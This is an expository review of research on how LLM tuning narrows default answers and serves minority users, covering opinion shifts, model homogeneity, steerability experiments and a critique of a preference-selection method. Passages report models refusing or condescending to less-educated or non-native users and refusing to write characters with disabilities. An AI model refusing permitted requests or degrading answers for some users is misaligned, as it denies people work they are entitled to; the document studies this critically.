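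The results for languages were more encouraging. Ryan and colleagues tested Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. Tuning significantly improved multiple-choice reading comprehension in most languages and caused no significant declines. Tülu 2, a model based on Llama, improved in all nine languages on this task and in six on a second task, which required models to extract an answer from a passage.

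The languages in the supervised data explain much of this. Tülu's developers meant to build an English assistant, but 13.1% of their data was in other languages. Zephyr's supervised data was 99.9% English, and its scores on the extraction task fell significantly in six of the nine languages. All four preference-tuned models got worse at extracting answers in Bengali, with drops ranging from 0.8% for Starling to 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat. Tülu's data contained only 71 Bengali examples, and Zephyr's contained none.

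To study opinions, the researchers used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 0.3 percentage points closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion. After tuning, the gap was 4.5 points. The same gap between the United States and China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before tuning, but 3.5 points closer to American opinion afterward. The other models showed similar trends. Agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States.

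The shift can't simply be attributed to American annotators. Tülu, Starling and Zephyr learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4, and only Llama 2 Chat used human feedback. Meta did not release the version of Llama 2 Chat from before preference tuning, so the effect of the human judgements can't be separated from that of supervised training. When Ryan and colleagues repeated the opinion test on two models from Chinese companies, the answers of Yi, which had gone through supervised training only, also moved away from Jordan, China and Nigeria relative to the United States.

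### Similar answers from different models

A user whom one model's default doesn't suit benefits from trying another model only if it answers differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 100 open-ended requests from real users. They drew 50 answers per request from each model and measured how similar the answers were using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

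Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that these scores lack a suitable baseline (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1–0.2. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will score higher than that even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8. The models' answers to the same request did so about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

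They also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and without a sample of human answers, nobody can tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such a sample, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

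Jiang and colleagues also examined how well reward models fit people with different tastes. They compared six reward models' scores for each answer with the average rating from 25 people. The scores and ratings agreed less closely when answers divided the raters or were similar in quality. Part of this drop is expected with any scoring method, because small rating errors can reorder answers with nearly equal averages, and averages are less certain when raters disagree. The result still shows that reward models are less reliable for contested answers, but not which raters' preferences the models' scores match best.

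### Viewpoints and stories that models miss

*Overton pluralism* is the extent to which a single answer represents the range of views people hold on a question. To measure it, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people, a sample designed to represent the United States. The study covered 60 questions and eight models. Participants rated how well each answer represented their own view, and the researchers used these ratings to group participants into clusters of opinion. A model's score is the share of clusters whose ratings of its answer exceed a threshold.

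The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest, so a typical answer failed to represent more than half of the clusters. Because clusters can differ in size, the share of people left out may be different. A perfect score would also require an answer that represents every cluster, which some users would find long-winded or evasive. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such scores depend on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. Coverage can also shrink as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer viewpoints once they had information about the user's beliefs.

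Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, supply the human comparison that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks. They collected three kinds of human response: uses for a rope, lists of unrelated words, and Harry Potter stories by fans. They embedded each response as a point and drew a neighbourhood around it, much as Mao and colleagues do with preference directions. The radius is the median distance from a human response to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. Two metrics follow:

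- *LLM Coverage* is the share of human responses that have at least one model response within the radius.
- *In-Boundary Rate* is the share of model responses that lie within the radius of at least one human response.

A model that suggested only lassoing cattle could have a perfect In-Boundary Rate but very low coverage. As a benchmark, the researchers measured how well a second human sample of the same size covered the first. They tested five open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Ministral-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The table shows the models' averages at a temperature of 1.

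| Task | Coverage: models | Coverage: second human sample | In-Boundary Rate: models | In-Boundary Rate: second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 49.5% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Unrelated words | 55.2% | 89.4% | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| Harry Potter stories | 53.4% | 88.5% | 95.9% | 89.9% |

Nearly everything the models wrote resembled something a person had written, but they missed about half of what people write. At a temperature of 0.3, coverage fell to 21%, 22% and 40%. Larger models had no consistent advantage, and the combined output of several models still covered less than the single human sample. The shortfall was greatest for unusual responses. Its size also depends on the radius: for the stories, averaged over both temperatures, the models' coverage was 53% of the human benchmark at the standard radius, 36% at a smaller one and 70% at a larger one.

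Yang and colleagues then compared 1,085 fan-written passages that Qwen2.5-7B had covered with 915 that it had missed. The covered passages were 30 percentage points more likely to name a character from the Harry Potter books and 20 points more likely to use a setting from them. They also contained more dialogue. The missed passages more often included characters from outside the series and contained more sentence fragments.

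*Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread*, an abstract on the same framework, says that models also rarely produce the "relationship-diverse" work typical of fan communities, but the evidence is weak. Romances between a man and a woman were 6 points more common among the covered passages, but romances between men were only 3 points less common, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison is also uneven. The models wrote complete stories of 200–250 words, while the human texts were excerpts of that length from a fan fiction site, which may be why the human texts seem more fragmentary. Fans may also ask a model for different stories than they write for each other. The study shows that models have a narrower range than a community of writers, but it doesn't show how many users are dissatisfied as a result.

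### Worse answers for some users

In the studies of opinions and stories, a mismatch counts as poor service only if the user wanted something different. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), a study from MIT, found a gap that doesn't depend on the user's preferences. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B answered less accurately and refused more often when the prompt described the user as less educated or as a non-native speaker of English. Some responses were condescending or mocked the way the user spoke.

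This is a gap in quality because a person's schooling doesn't change which answer is correct, and people who ask factual questions want correct answers. If a model answers a question for one user and refuses the same question from another, the second user doesn't get an answer that she wanted and the model could have given. Her preference may be ordinary. Truthfulness was the value PRISM's participants mentioned most often, so a map of preference directions would place her well inside the region that training covers and wouldn't show the problem.

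The dialect gap that Ryan and colleagues found is similar, because Indian and American players both want the model to guess the right word. The MIT study did not measure effects on actual users, who seldom state their level of education. A model would have to infer it from their writing, and the harm could be smaller or larger than in the experiment.

### What pretraining and tuning each contribute

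Pretraining seems to matter most for subjects that tuning rarely covers. Ryan and colleagues had Starling's reward model score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which one has the best flag. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with the one Americans gave in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the language model tuned with this reward model did not adopt its ranking, and instead ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral did. A biased reward model may therefore have little effect on questions that never come up in tuning.

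Supervised training accounts for much of the change in the open models of 2023 and 2024, including most of the dialect gap and many of the gains and losses in other languages. The shift towards American opinion occurred during tuning as a whole, but in Yi it happened without preference tuning.

The clearest evidence against preference tuning itself comes from a narrower experiment by Yuan and colleagues. They fitted a model to human-written answers, then ran DPO on pairs of those answers. The model became better at predicting which answers people preferred but worse at reproducing the range of answers people gave. Because people wrote all the answers, text from other models can't explain the loss. But the experiment measured variety in general, so it doesn't show that any particular group was worse off.

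Most of the other studies tested only finished models, so they can't show which stage of training narrowed the default. These include the work by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, in which 21 models matched 41% of people's preference scores. Jiang and colleagues don't settle why models resemble each other, but they mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes. The extra refusals in the MIT study probably come from tuning, because base models don't normally decline requests. The lower accuracy could come from pretraining or tuning. A base model learns to continue text plausibly, and it may have learned that errors are more likely after certain descriptions of a person.

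None of this evidence shows how much preference tuning contributes to the gaps in today's most widely used models. To find out, a developer could train one current base model on example answers and make three copies. The first copy would continue with supervised training on the answers in the preference data, all weighted equally. The second would be tuned on preferences from a representative pool of people, and the third on preferences from the same pool without one group, such as Nigerians. Nigerians and members of other groups would then judge the default answers of every version, including the base model, and write their own answers for comparison. The base model would need a few worked examples in its prompt to attempt the task properly.

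If the base model already gave Nigerians worse answers than it gave others, pretraining would be at least partly responsible. A gap that first appeared after training on the example answers would suggest that those examples caused it. If the second copy served Nigerians worse than the first, the cause would be averaging or optimisation, and repeating the tuning at several values of β would help distinguish between them. If only the third copy served them worse, the cause would be missing data. Developers of open models could run this test now, but for closed models only the companies have the intermediate versions it requires.

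## Whether a minority user can get the answer by asking for it

The case for a shared default depends on whether requests such as "two sentences, please" still work after training has narrowed what the model says unprompted. In a controlled experiment, strong training toward one side of a disagreement left a model almost unable to choose the other side when told to. Released models seem to have lost much less of this ability, and some preference tuning has made models better at following requests.

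### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions that Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence. Each dimension has two opposing poles, and each action expresses one of them.

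The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which made 12 runs for every combination of model and method. They used supervised training on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. To see whether the effects would spread to new topics, they held back all questions about work and family and a third of the rest. That left 1,417 questions for training and 1,536 for testing. They scored three things:

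- *Default* is the share of questions on which the model picks the trained pole's action when the prompt names no point of view.
- *Steerability* is the share on which it follows instructions. The prompt describes one pole as a principle that the model must follow without exception, and a separate prompt does the same for the other pole. A question counts only if the model picks the requested action both times.
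- *Recognition* uses the same descriptions but asks which action matches the principle, whatever the model itself would choose. Again, it must be right for both poles.

Random guessing would score about 25% on steerability and recognition, and always picking the same action would score zero. The researchers also removed the options and had the models answer in their own words. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated these answers on a seven-point scale between the two poles.

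The table shows averages for Llama-3.1 on held-out questions. The last column shows results after a repair described below. In the free-form rows, a score of 4 means a balanced answer, and 7 means full support for the trained pole (default) or the requested pole (steerability).

| Measure | Before training | After supervised training towards one pole | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
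| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steerability | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The default starts at 50% because the average includes training runs towards both poles. Steerability fell to 27% after 48 training steps, about a tenth of one pass through the data. By the end it was about 1%, even on questions about work and family, which the model had never trained on. In the five dimensions where the original model clearly favoured one pole, steerability fell faster when training pushed against that preference.

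Free-form answers changed later and less than multiple-choice answers. When the prompt asked for the side opposed to training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.94 after 48 steps and 4.89 after 1,314, then ended at 5.12. At step 1,314, the model picked the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question regardless of the instruction, but its free-form answers still leaned towards the requested side. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form answers followed instructions well through most of supervised training and got worse only at the last two checkpoints.

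Most people ask chatbots for text, so the free-form results are the better guide to ordinary use. But few users word their requests as forcefully as the researchers, whose free-form prompt warned the model that an answer contradicting the requested viewpoint was wrong.

### How hard training pushes

With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely to one side at every optimisation strength tested, from β = 0.5 to β = 20. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 but fell below 25% at β = 20. So the weakly trained model had a one-sided default but still usually switched when asked, and the argument for shared defaults depends on that combination.

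The RLHF results are harder to interpret. The default moved towards the trained pole on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and about 90% or more at most higher values. These values of β look large because the reward models gave the two actions only slightly different scores. In the run that rewarded competitive achievement, the median gap was 0.08, which by the formula for the tuned model's odds multiplies the starting odds by 2.2 at β = 10 and by 55 at β = 50.

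On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell faster at larger β. In free-form answers, it depended on how long training lasted, and the models under weak pressure ended up the least steerable, rated 4.31 at β = 10 compared with 5.38 at β = 1,000. Weaker pressure therefore does not reliably preserve steerability. Both sets of scores are also incomplete. Most RLHF runs left less than 40% of the model's probability on the two answer letters, so the multiple-choice scores cover only part of what the model might have written. At the two largest values of β, the judge rejected about a third of the free-form answers as malformed.

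### When the training labels disagree

In all these runs, every training label favoured the same side. Real annotators disagree, so Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs with the labels flipped on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. Each question still had a single label, as most of InstructGPT's comparisons did, so the disagreement appeared only between questions. The table shows how often the final models picked the majority's action by default.

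| Labels favouring the trained pole | β = 5 | β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

A 75% majority had much the same effect as unanimity because the reward models learned the majority's view as a general rule. They gave the majority's action the higher score on at least 83% of held-out questions in every run, and on more than 90% in most runs. Most of the minority's influence had disappeared before the language model began to train on those scores.

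The 55% majority produced much weaker reward models. The median gap between the two actions' scores was 0.01 or less, and the scores favoured the majority on only about two-thirds of held-out questions. But at β = 1,000, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the model should choose the higher-scoring action on nearly every question. It should therefore side with the majority about two-thirds of the time, which is close to the 70% in the table.

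Dierking and colleagues discuss these runs as evidence about the default. A 75% majority gave the language model nearly the same signal as unanimity, so it probably harmed steerability in a similar way. The effect of a 55% majority is harder to guess. Each reward model also learned from only 219 to 254 comparisons about a single value, whereas a commercial reward model learns from many kinds of dispute, and some of its data favor responses that follow the prompt.

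### Unable or unwilling

When a user asks for a religious reply and gets a secular one, the model may be unable to tell which reply fits the request, or it may be able to tell and still not comply. Dierking and colleagues call the first a "can't" failure and the second a "won't" failure. They classify a failure as "won't" if the model passes the recognition test for that question, and as "can't" otherwise.

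Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. The researchers then tried to repair the Llama-3.1 copies that had finished supervised training by training them further only on recognition questions, which covered both poles. After a small number of updates, steerability rose from near zero to over 90%. It also recovered to 94% on work and 93% on family, which the repair did not cover.

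The repair mostly left the trained default in place. In 10 of the 12 runs, the repaired model still picked the trained pole on at least 92% of questions, although in one run the figure dropped to 35%. The repair also made free-form answers worse. On average, the judge rejected 13% of the repaired models' free-form answers as malformed, and in one run it rejected 79%.

The experiment is good evidence that a developer can keep a narrow default and restore the response to requests, but weaker evidence that the models had lost the ability to recognise the other view. A model that could no longer interpret the descriptions would score about 25% by guessing. The trained models' score of 11% suggests that they often picked their usual action regardless of the question. The quick recovery and the free-form answers also suggest that the models retained much of the knowledge.

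The link between recognition and steerability looks weaker in a second dataset. The researchers trained Llama-3.1 on Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposing majority views. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Even before training, the model followed instructions on many questions for which it failed the recognition test. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, well above the original 46%. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The two tests use similarly worded prompts, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a similar task.

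The repair requires someone to describe the neglected view and write questions about it. That is feasible for a known dispute, such as individual choice versus group loyalty, but it helps less when a user has a preference nobody anticipated.

These results all come from a deliberately one-sided training signal and one training run per setting. Dierking and colleagues say the setup does not characterise deployed models, which learn many objectives and values together. They also propose a training objective that controls how often each view appears by default, but leave open whether it preserves steerability.

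### Base models and their tuned versions

Comparisons of released models are closer to what users encounter, but they can't isolate one cause. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. It also introduced a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many of these tasks, the model sees some of one person's earlier answers or ratings and has to predict the next one. To do well, it must let those examples override what it would otherwise predict.

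The tuned versions were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what such models train on. The researchers tried several prompt formats on the tuned models and kept the best result, so a badly chosen format is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, tuning raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two, so the models had not lost the ability to learn from examples in general.

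Some of the drops in accuracy were small. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% and Llama's from 41.6% to 39.4%. The probability Gemma gave to the person's real answer fell far more, from a typical value of about 22% before tuning to under 2% after it (its average loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, rose from 1.50 to 4.10). The tuned model was wrong only slightly more often, but it was much more confident in its wrong answers.

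This test concerns a model's ability to infer preferences that a user shows but does not state, such as the style of three of her own emails that she pastes in when she wants a fourth like them. When a user states the preference, as in "two sentences, please," the model needs to follow an instruction, and tuning helps a great deal with that. When Sorensen and colleagues gave models only a description of a task with many possible answers, the tuned versions wrote a valid answer more than 70% of the time and the base versions less than 20%.

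Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is supervised training on the same kind of material. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by examples in random order, and the model learns only from predicting the outputs. At the first output it has seen no examples, so it does best by spreading probability over everything that fits the description. Each further example lets it narrow the range. On five multiple-choice datasets from sources outside the training data, the method gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy improved in three, fell in two and did not change significantly in the other ten.

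The resulting models generally did worse than the instruction-tuned ones on ordinary capability tests, and they often ignored requirements such as "in five words". A user who wants a short answer about the necklace might therefore do worse with a model trained to adapt to people's preferences than with a standard assistant.

### Unusual combinations of views

A person whose opinions don't match her demographic group may have more trouble getting a model to reflect her views by asking than someone who fits the stereotype. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, using seven models that developers have since replaced. Each prompt described a person by a demographic trait and an opinion, and the model had to write statements that this person would agree with. Some pairings were typical, and others were *incongruous*, meaning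 people with the trait are less likely to hold the opinion, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt.

The models supported the requested opinion 9.7 percentage points less often for incongruous pairings than for typical ones. The gap was widest in politics, where 92.5% of statements supported the requested opinion for typical pairings and 75.9% did for incongruous ones. When a model failed, it often wrote the stereotypical opinion even though the prompt had stated the opposite. Many people hold such combinations of views. In Pew's data, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most closely tied to the other side.

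The same study provides some of the best evidence that preference tuning doesn't stop models from following requests. It tested two of its models before and after DPO. For incongruous political pairings, DPO raised success from 63.8% to 69.5% in the smaller model and from 75.6% to 81.5% in the larger one. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to better instruction-following. That would also explain why their result differs from that of Dierking and colleagues, whose training data rewarded one value and contained no requests to adopt another.

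A model's default answers also poorly predicted which side it would argue more successfully on request. Liu and colleagues asked each model the original survey questions and compared its answers with its success at arguing each side. The side it favoured by default was the one it argued more successfully only 51.5% of the time, about the same as chance.

However, the models that followed instructions best also wrote the most uniform statements. GPT-3.5 always supported the requested opinion for typical political pairings, but it had the lowest diversity of the seven models on both of the study's measures. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* offers a formula for checking whether a request brings a model closer to a group's real views:

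$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

*P*₀ is the model's default distribution of answers, *P*ₛ₌g is its distribution when the prompt asks for group *g*, and *P*ᴴ is the distribution of answers that members of the group give. *D* measures the distance between two distributions, and Δ is how much that distance shrinks when the prompt asks for the group. Suppose 70% of a group supports a policy, and the model's default answers support it 20% of the time. If its answers always support the policy when it is asked to speak for the group, the distance falls from 50 points to 30, so Δ is 20. The answers are closer to the group's overall, but they no longer represent the 30% who disagree.

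Newer studies report related failures. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) finds that models given conflicting traits often settle on one consistent outlook and drop the traits that don't fit it. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that one model sometimes refused to write an introduction for a character with an intellectual disability because it treated the request as stereotyping. Models also refused characters they considered contradictory, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant. But playing a character differs from serving a user, since a liberal who wants arguments for military spending can ask for them without mentioning her politics.

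### Differences between released models

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) measured how far several released models shifted when a prompt told them to answer as someone who holds a given value more or less strongly. Claude-4 and Phi-4 shifted little, especially when the prompt asked for weaker support for the value. GPT-4.1, Qwen3, gpt-oss and Mistral-3.1 shifted more consistently, though they too shifted further towards a value than away from it. A request that works with one assistant may therefore fail with another.

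Asking may also work in one language and fail in another. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) prompted models to favour either government power or individual rights, then asked about measures that restrict rights. Gemma 3 27B shifted a lot in every language. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the prompts in English, but its answers shifted much more in other languages. Low steerability is not always a fault, since many people would want a model to resist being talked into supporting such measures. But a deliberate policy should apply in every language, so the difference suggests that some of the resistance depends on which languages the training covered.

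### A test on a deployed model

None of these studies lets people with minority preferences put their own requests to a current assistant and judge the results. In a decisive test, researchers would first find out what the assistant does by default, then recruit users who want something else and have them do this. Some would have common preferences, such as shorter answers, and others would have preferences shared by perhaps one user in 50. Comparing these two groups is fairer than comparing minority users with people who like the default, because a model that ignored every request would still satisfy people who like the default.

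Rare requests may also be harder to fulfil, so human writers would attempt each one first, and the researchers would keep only those the writers could meet. The users would then ask in their own words and see the assistant's answer next to its default answer, without knowing which was which. They would say whether either gave them what they had asked for. If common requests succeeded 95% of the time and rare ones 90%, the researchers would need about 430 independent requests of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

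*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests further checks. A request should still work when the user rephrases it, and it should not disturb the assistant's unrelated abilities. After a failure, the researchers could show the assistant two human-written answers and ask which one fits the request. They should also repeat the request more forcefully and with an example, because the choice between answers alone can make a strong habit look like ignorance. If firmer wording works, users could save it in their standing instructions.

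Outside researchers could run all of this through an ordinary chat interface to establish whether rare requests fail more often. But only the company could find out whether preference tuning is the cause, because it has the intermediate versions of the model.

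## Whether quality falls unpredictably on rare preferences

A user can get the unusual kind of answer they asked for, but the answer can still be vaguer or less accurate than one given to someone with ordinary tastes. Mao and colleagues go further, writing that a model's performance "can degrade unpredictably" when a preference lies in a coverage gap. The only source they cite there is *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a 2020 test of academic knowledge unrelated to users' preferences. The claim therefore rests on their own experiments, which centre on a model that takes its instructions as numbers.

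### A model that follows numeric weights

Wang and colleagues built that model using *directional preference alignment* (DPA). The model's system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's question, gives one weight for helpfulness and one for verbosity. Training teaches the model to write the response with the highest weighted score. For example, weights of 80 and −60 should produce a helpful, short answer.

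The method needs a reward model that scores several attributes separately. Wang and colleagues fitted one to 37,000 responses that people had rated for verbosity and four other qualities, and to a larger set that GPT-4 had rated. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in four rounds. The basic procedure was:

1. Take a prompt and draw five preference directions at random.
2. Have the current model write 16 responses for each direction.
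3. Keep the response with the highest weighted score for that direction.
4. Train the model to give that response when it sees the same prompt and weights.

The DPA-trained model combined helpfulness and brevity better than a DPO-trained version of Mistral-7B when scored by the reward model, but it was only competitive with DPO when GPT-4-turbo judged the answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4-turbo reflect different preferences, so an improvement on one measure may not show up on the other.

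### Borrowing answers from nearby preferences

Mao and colleagues start from the idea that a model may do badly on an unfamiliar direction but better on directions close to it. Their method, *Robust Preference Selection* (RPS), requires no further training:

1. Choose five directions within 30° of the user's target.
2. Generate one answer for each, with that direction's weights in the prompt.
3. Score all five answers with the DPA reward model, using the target's weights.
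4. Give the user the answer with the highest score.

For comparison, they generated five answers at the target itself and picked the best in the same way. Both methods took the same time and memory, so extra computation can't explain any difference between them.

They also offer a theorem, which says that the best of the neighbours' answers has a higher expected score on the target than the best of the five answers written for it. It has two assumptions. The first is that quality falls on unfamiliar preferences: answers written for a neighbouring direction are at least as likely to exceed any given score as answers written for the target, and sometimes more likely. The second is that turning the direction slightly changes an answer's score only slightly. If *v* is the target, *v*ᵢ a neighbour at an angle α from it, and **r** the answer's vector of attribute scores, then

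$$|v\cdot \mathbf{r} - v_i\cdot \mathbf{r}| \le 2R\sin(\alpha/2)$$

where *R* is the greatest length that **r** can have.

The first assumption is the claim in dispute, so the theorem cannot support that claim. The two assumptions also don't guarantee the conclusion, because the first compares answers using the weights they were written for, while RPS selects them using the target's weights. Suppose the target is 45°, which weights helpfulness and verbosity equally, and the answers written for it score 60 on both. Their weighted score is 84.9. Suppose answers written for a neighbour at 15° score 85 for helpfulness and 20 for verbosity. Their score is 87.3 on their own weights, which satisfies the first assumption, but only 74.2 on the target's weights, so a user who got the best of them would be worse off. The second assumption also holds, since it permits an error of about 45 points for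 directions 30° apart.

The conclusion follows if the neighbours' advantage in quality is larger than the error from changing direction. In the example, the advantage is 2.4 points and the error is 13. To check that the error is small in practice, Mao and colleagues measured how closely scores agreed after a turn of 5° or 10°. Their appendix reports correlations between 0.93 and 0.96 at 10°, but the main text gives 0.98–0.99 for both angles. They did not test 30°, the largest angle that RPS allows. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a uniform drop in scores, which could eliminate the neighbours' advantage.

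### The win rates

The experiment used three 7-billion-parameter Mistral models: the DPA model, Zephyr-7B-Beta (trained with DPO) and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (representing supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The prompts came from UltraFeedback (2,000), HelpSteer (503) and HelpSteer2 (518). All three models received the weights in their system prompts, at eight angles from 10° to 45°. GPT-4o-mini compared the RPS answer with the best of the five answers written at the target, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the comparison. The table shows how often each judge preferred the RPS answer at the smallest and largest angles.

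| Model and prompts | GPT-4o-mini, 10° | GPT-4o-mini, 45° | Claude, 10° | Claude, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, UltraFeedback | 55.1% | 69.1% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| DPA, HelpSteer | 56.1% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 52.2% |
| DPA, HelpSteer2 | 54.9% | 68.8% | 50.7% | 60.9% |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 51.5% | 51.7% | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| DPO, HelpSteer | 51.7% | 54.5% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| DPO, HelpSteer2 | 53.0% | 54.5% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
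| SFT, UltraFeedback | 51.8% | 52.4% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| SFT, HelpSteer | 54.3% | 59.8% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| SFT, HelpSteer2 | 52.1% | 94.3% | 52.3% | 83.5% |

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the advantage of RPS grows with the angle for the DPA model, but for the DPO model on UltraFeedback its win rate stays between 51.5% and 52.8% at every angle. With Claude as judge, the advantage is smaller in most cases, and for the DPA model on HelpSteer the win rate is lower at 45° than at 10°.

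Human judges compared the HelpSteer2 answers at two angles. At 20°, they preferred RPS in 50.6% of cases for the DPA model, 52.9% for DPO and 55.6% for SFT. At 45°, the figures were 72.1% for DPA, 50.4% for DPO and 85.5% for SFT. With 518 prompts, chance could move an even split by about four points either way, so the DPO results are consistent with no difference, but the DPA and SFT results at 45° are far too large to be due to chance.

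The exact sizes are uncertain. Mao and colleagues give the SFT model's average on HelpSteer2 as 67.3% in one place and 65.4% in another, while the rates they list for the eight angles average 68.0%. The average also depends heavily on the radius RPS uses to find neighbours. In a separate test on the same prompts, it was 55.7% at 20°, 67.3% at 30° and 55.9% at 40°.

### Whether the win rates show a decline

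Mao and colleagues interpret the rising win rates as evidence that answers written at the target get worse as the target becomes less familiar. This interpretation requires the target to be unfamiliar, which it was for the DPA model, because Wang and colleagues trained it only on directions from −45° to 0°, none of which rewards length (one passage about validation prints the opposite sign). RLHFlow, which distributes the model, also recommends starting at −15°.

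The other two models, Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct, had no training directions. They treat the weights as ordinary text in the prompt, so an angle of 45° is no farther from their training data than 10° under the definition of the gap. Yet Mistral-Instruct has the steepest rise in the table. Something other than distance from the training directions must be able to produce such a rise, and it could also affect the DPA model.

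The neighbouring directions are also less well covered by training than the explanation requires. For a target of 10°, they range from −20° to 40°, which partly overlaps the DPA model's training range. For a target of 45°, they range from 15° to 75°. The model trained on none of these directions, and those above 45° are farther from its training range than the target is. Yet GPT-4o-mini preferred RPS most often at 45°. Answers written for 15° may still have been better than those written for 45°, but the formal theorem assumes that every neighbour, including one at 75°, does at least as well as the target.

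A win rate compares two methods, so it can rise because one gets better or because the other gets worse. Absolute scores would help distinguish these cases, but Mao and colleagues report none. Those scores would also need a benchmark, because changing the weights changes the score of an identical answer. For example, an answer that scores 60 for helpfulness and 40 for verbosity has a weighted score of 66 at 10° and 71 at 45°. A fair test would compare the model's score at each angle with the best score a model could reach at that angle.

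Greater variety among the candidates could also explain much of the advantage. RPS uses five different sets of weights, so its answers probably differ more than five answers to one prompt, and the best of five tends to score higher when scores are more spread out. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and answers written for the target average 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The best of five then averages about 55.8. If the neighbours' answers average 49 with a standard deviation of 8, their best of five averages about 58.3. RPS would then win about 65% of comparisons, even though its typical answer was slightly worse and quality at the target had not fallen.

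Mao and colleagues could check this without generating any more text. RPS scores every candidate on the target's weights before it picks one, so they could compare the average scores of the two sets. If the neighbours' answers had the higher average, that would support their explanation. If only the best of those answers scored higher, variety would be the more likely cause.

However, variety alone is unlikely to explain a win rate of 94.3%, since even unlimited extra variety could not push the rate above 97% if the averages were equal. Something probably went wrong with many of the SFT model's answers to HelpSteer2 prompts at 45°, and the human votes support this. But with the same model and angle, the rate was only 52.4% on UltraFeedback. The model may have misunderstood the prompt's unusual equal weights on certain kinds of question, which would be a different problem from serving people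 with rare preferences poorly. Reading the losing answers would help to settle this.

### What the judges and the scores measured

Every direction in the experiment gives length a positive weight. Annotators commonly prefer longer answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about people with uncommon preferences. The losing answers can also be good. When a user asked for synonyms of "beautiful", the baseline gave ten and a short explanation, while RPS listed 50. GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer list because the weights favored verbosity.

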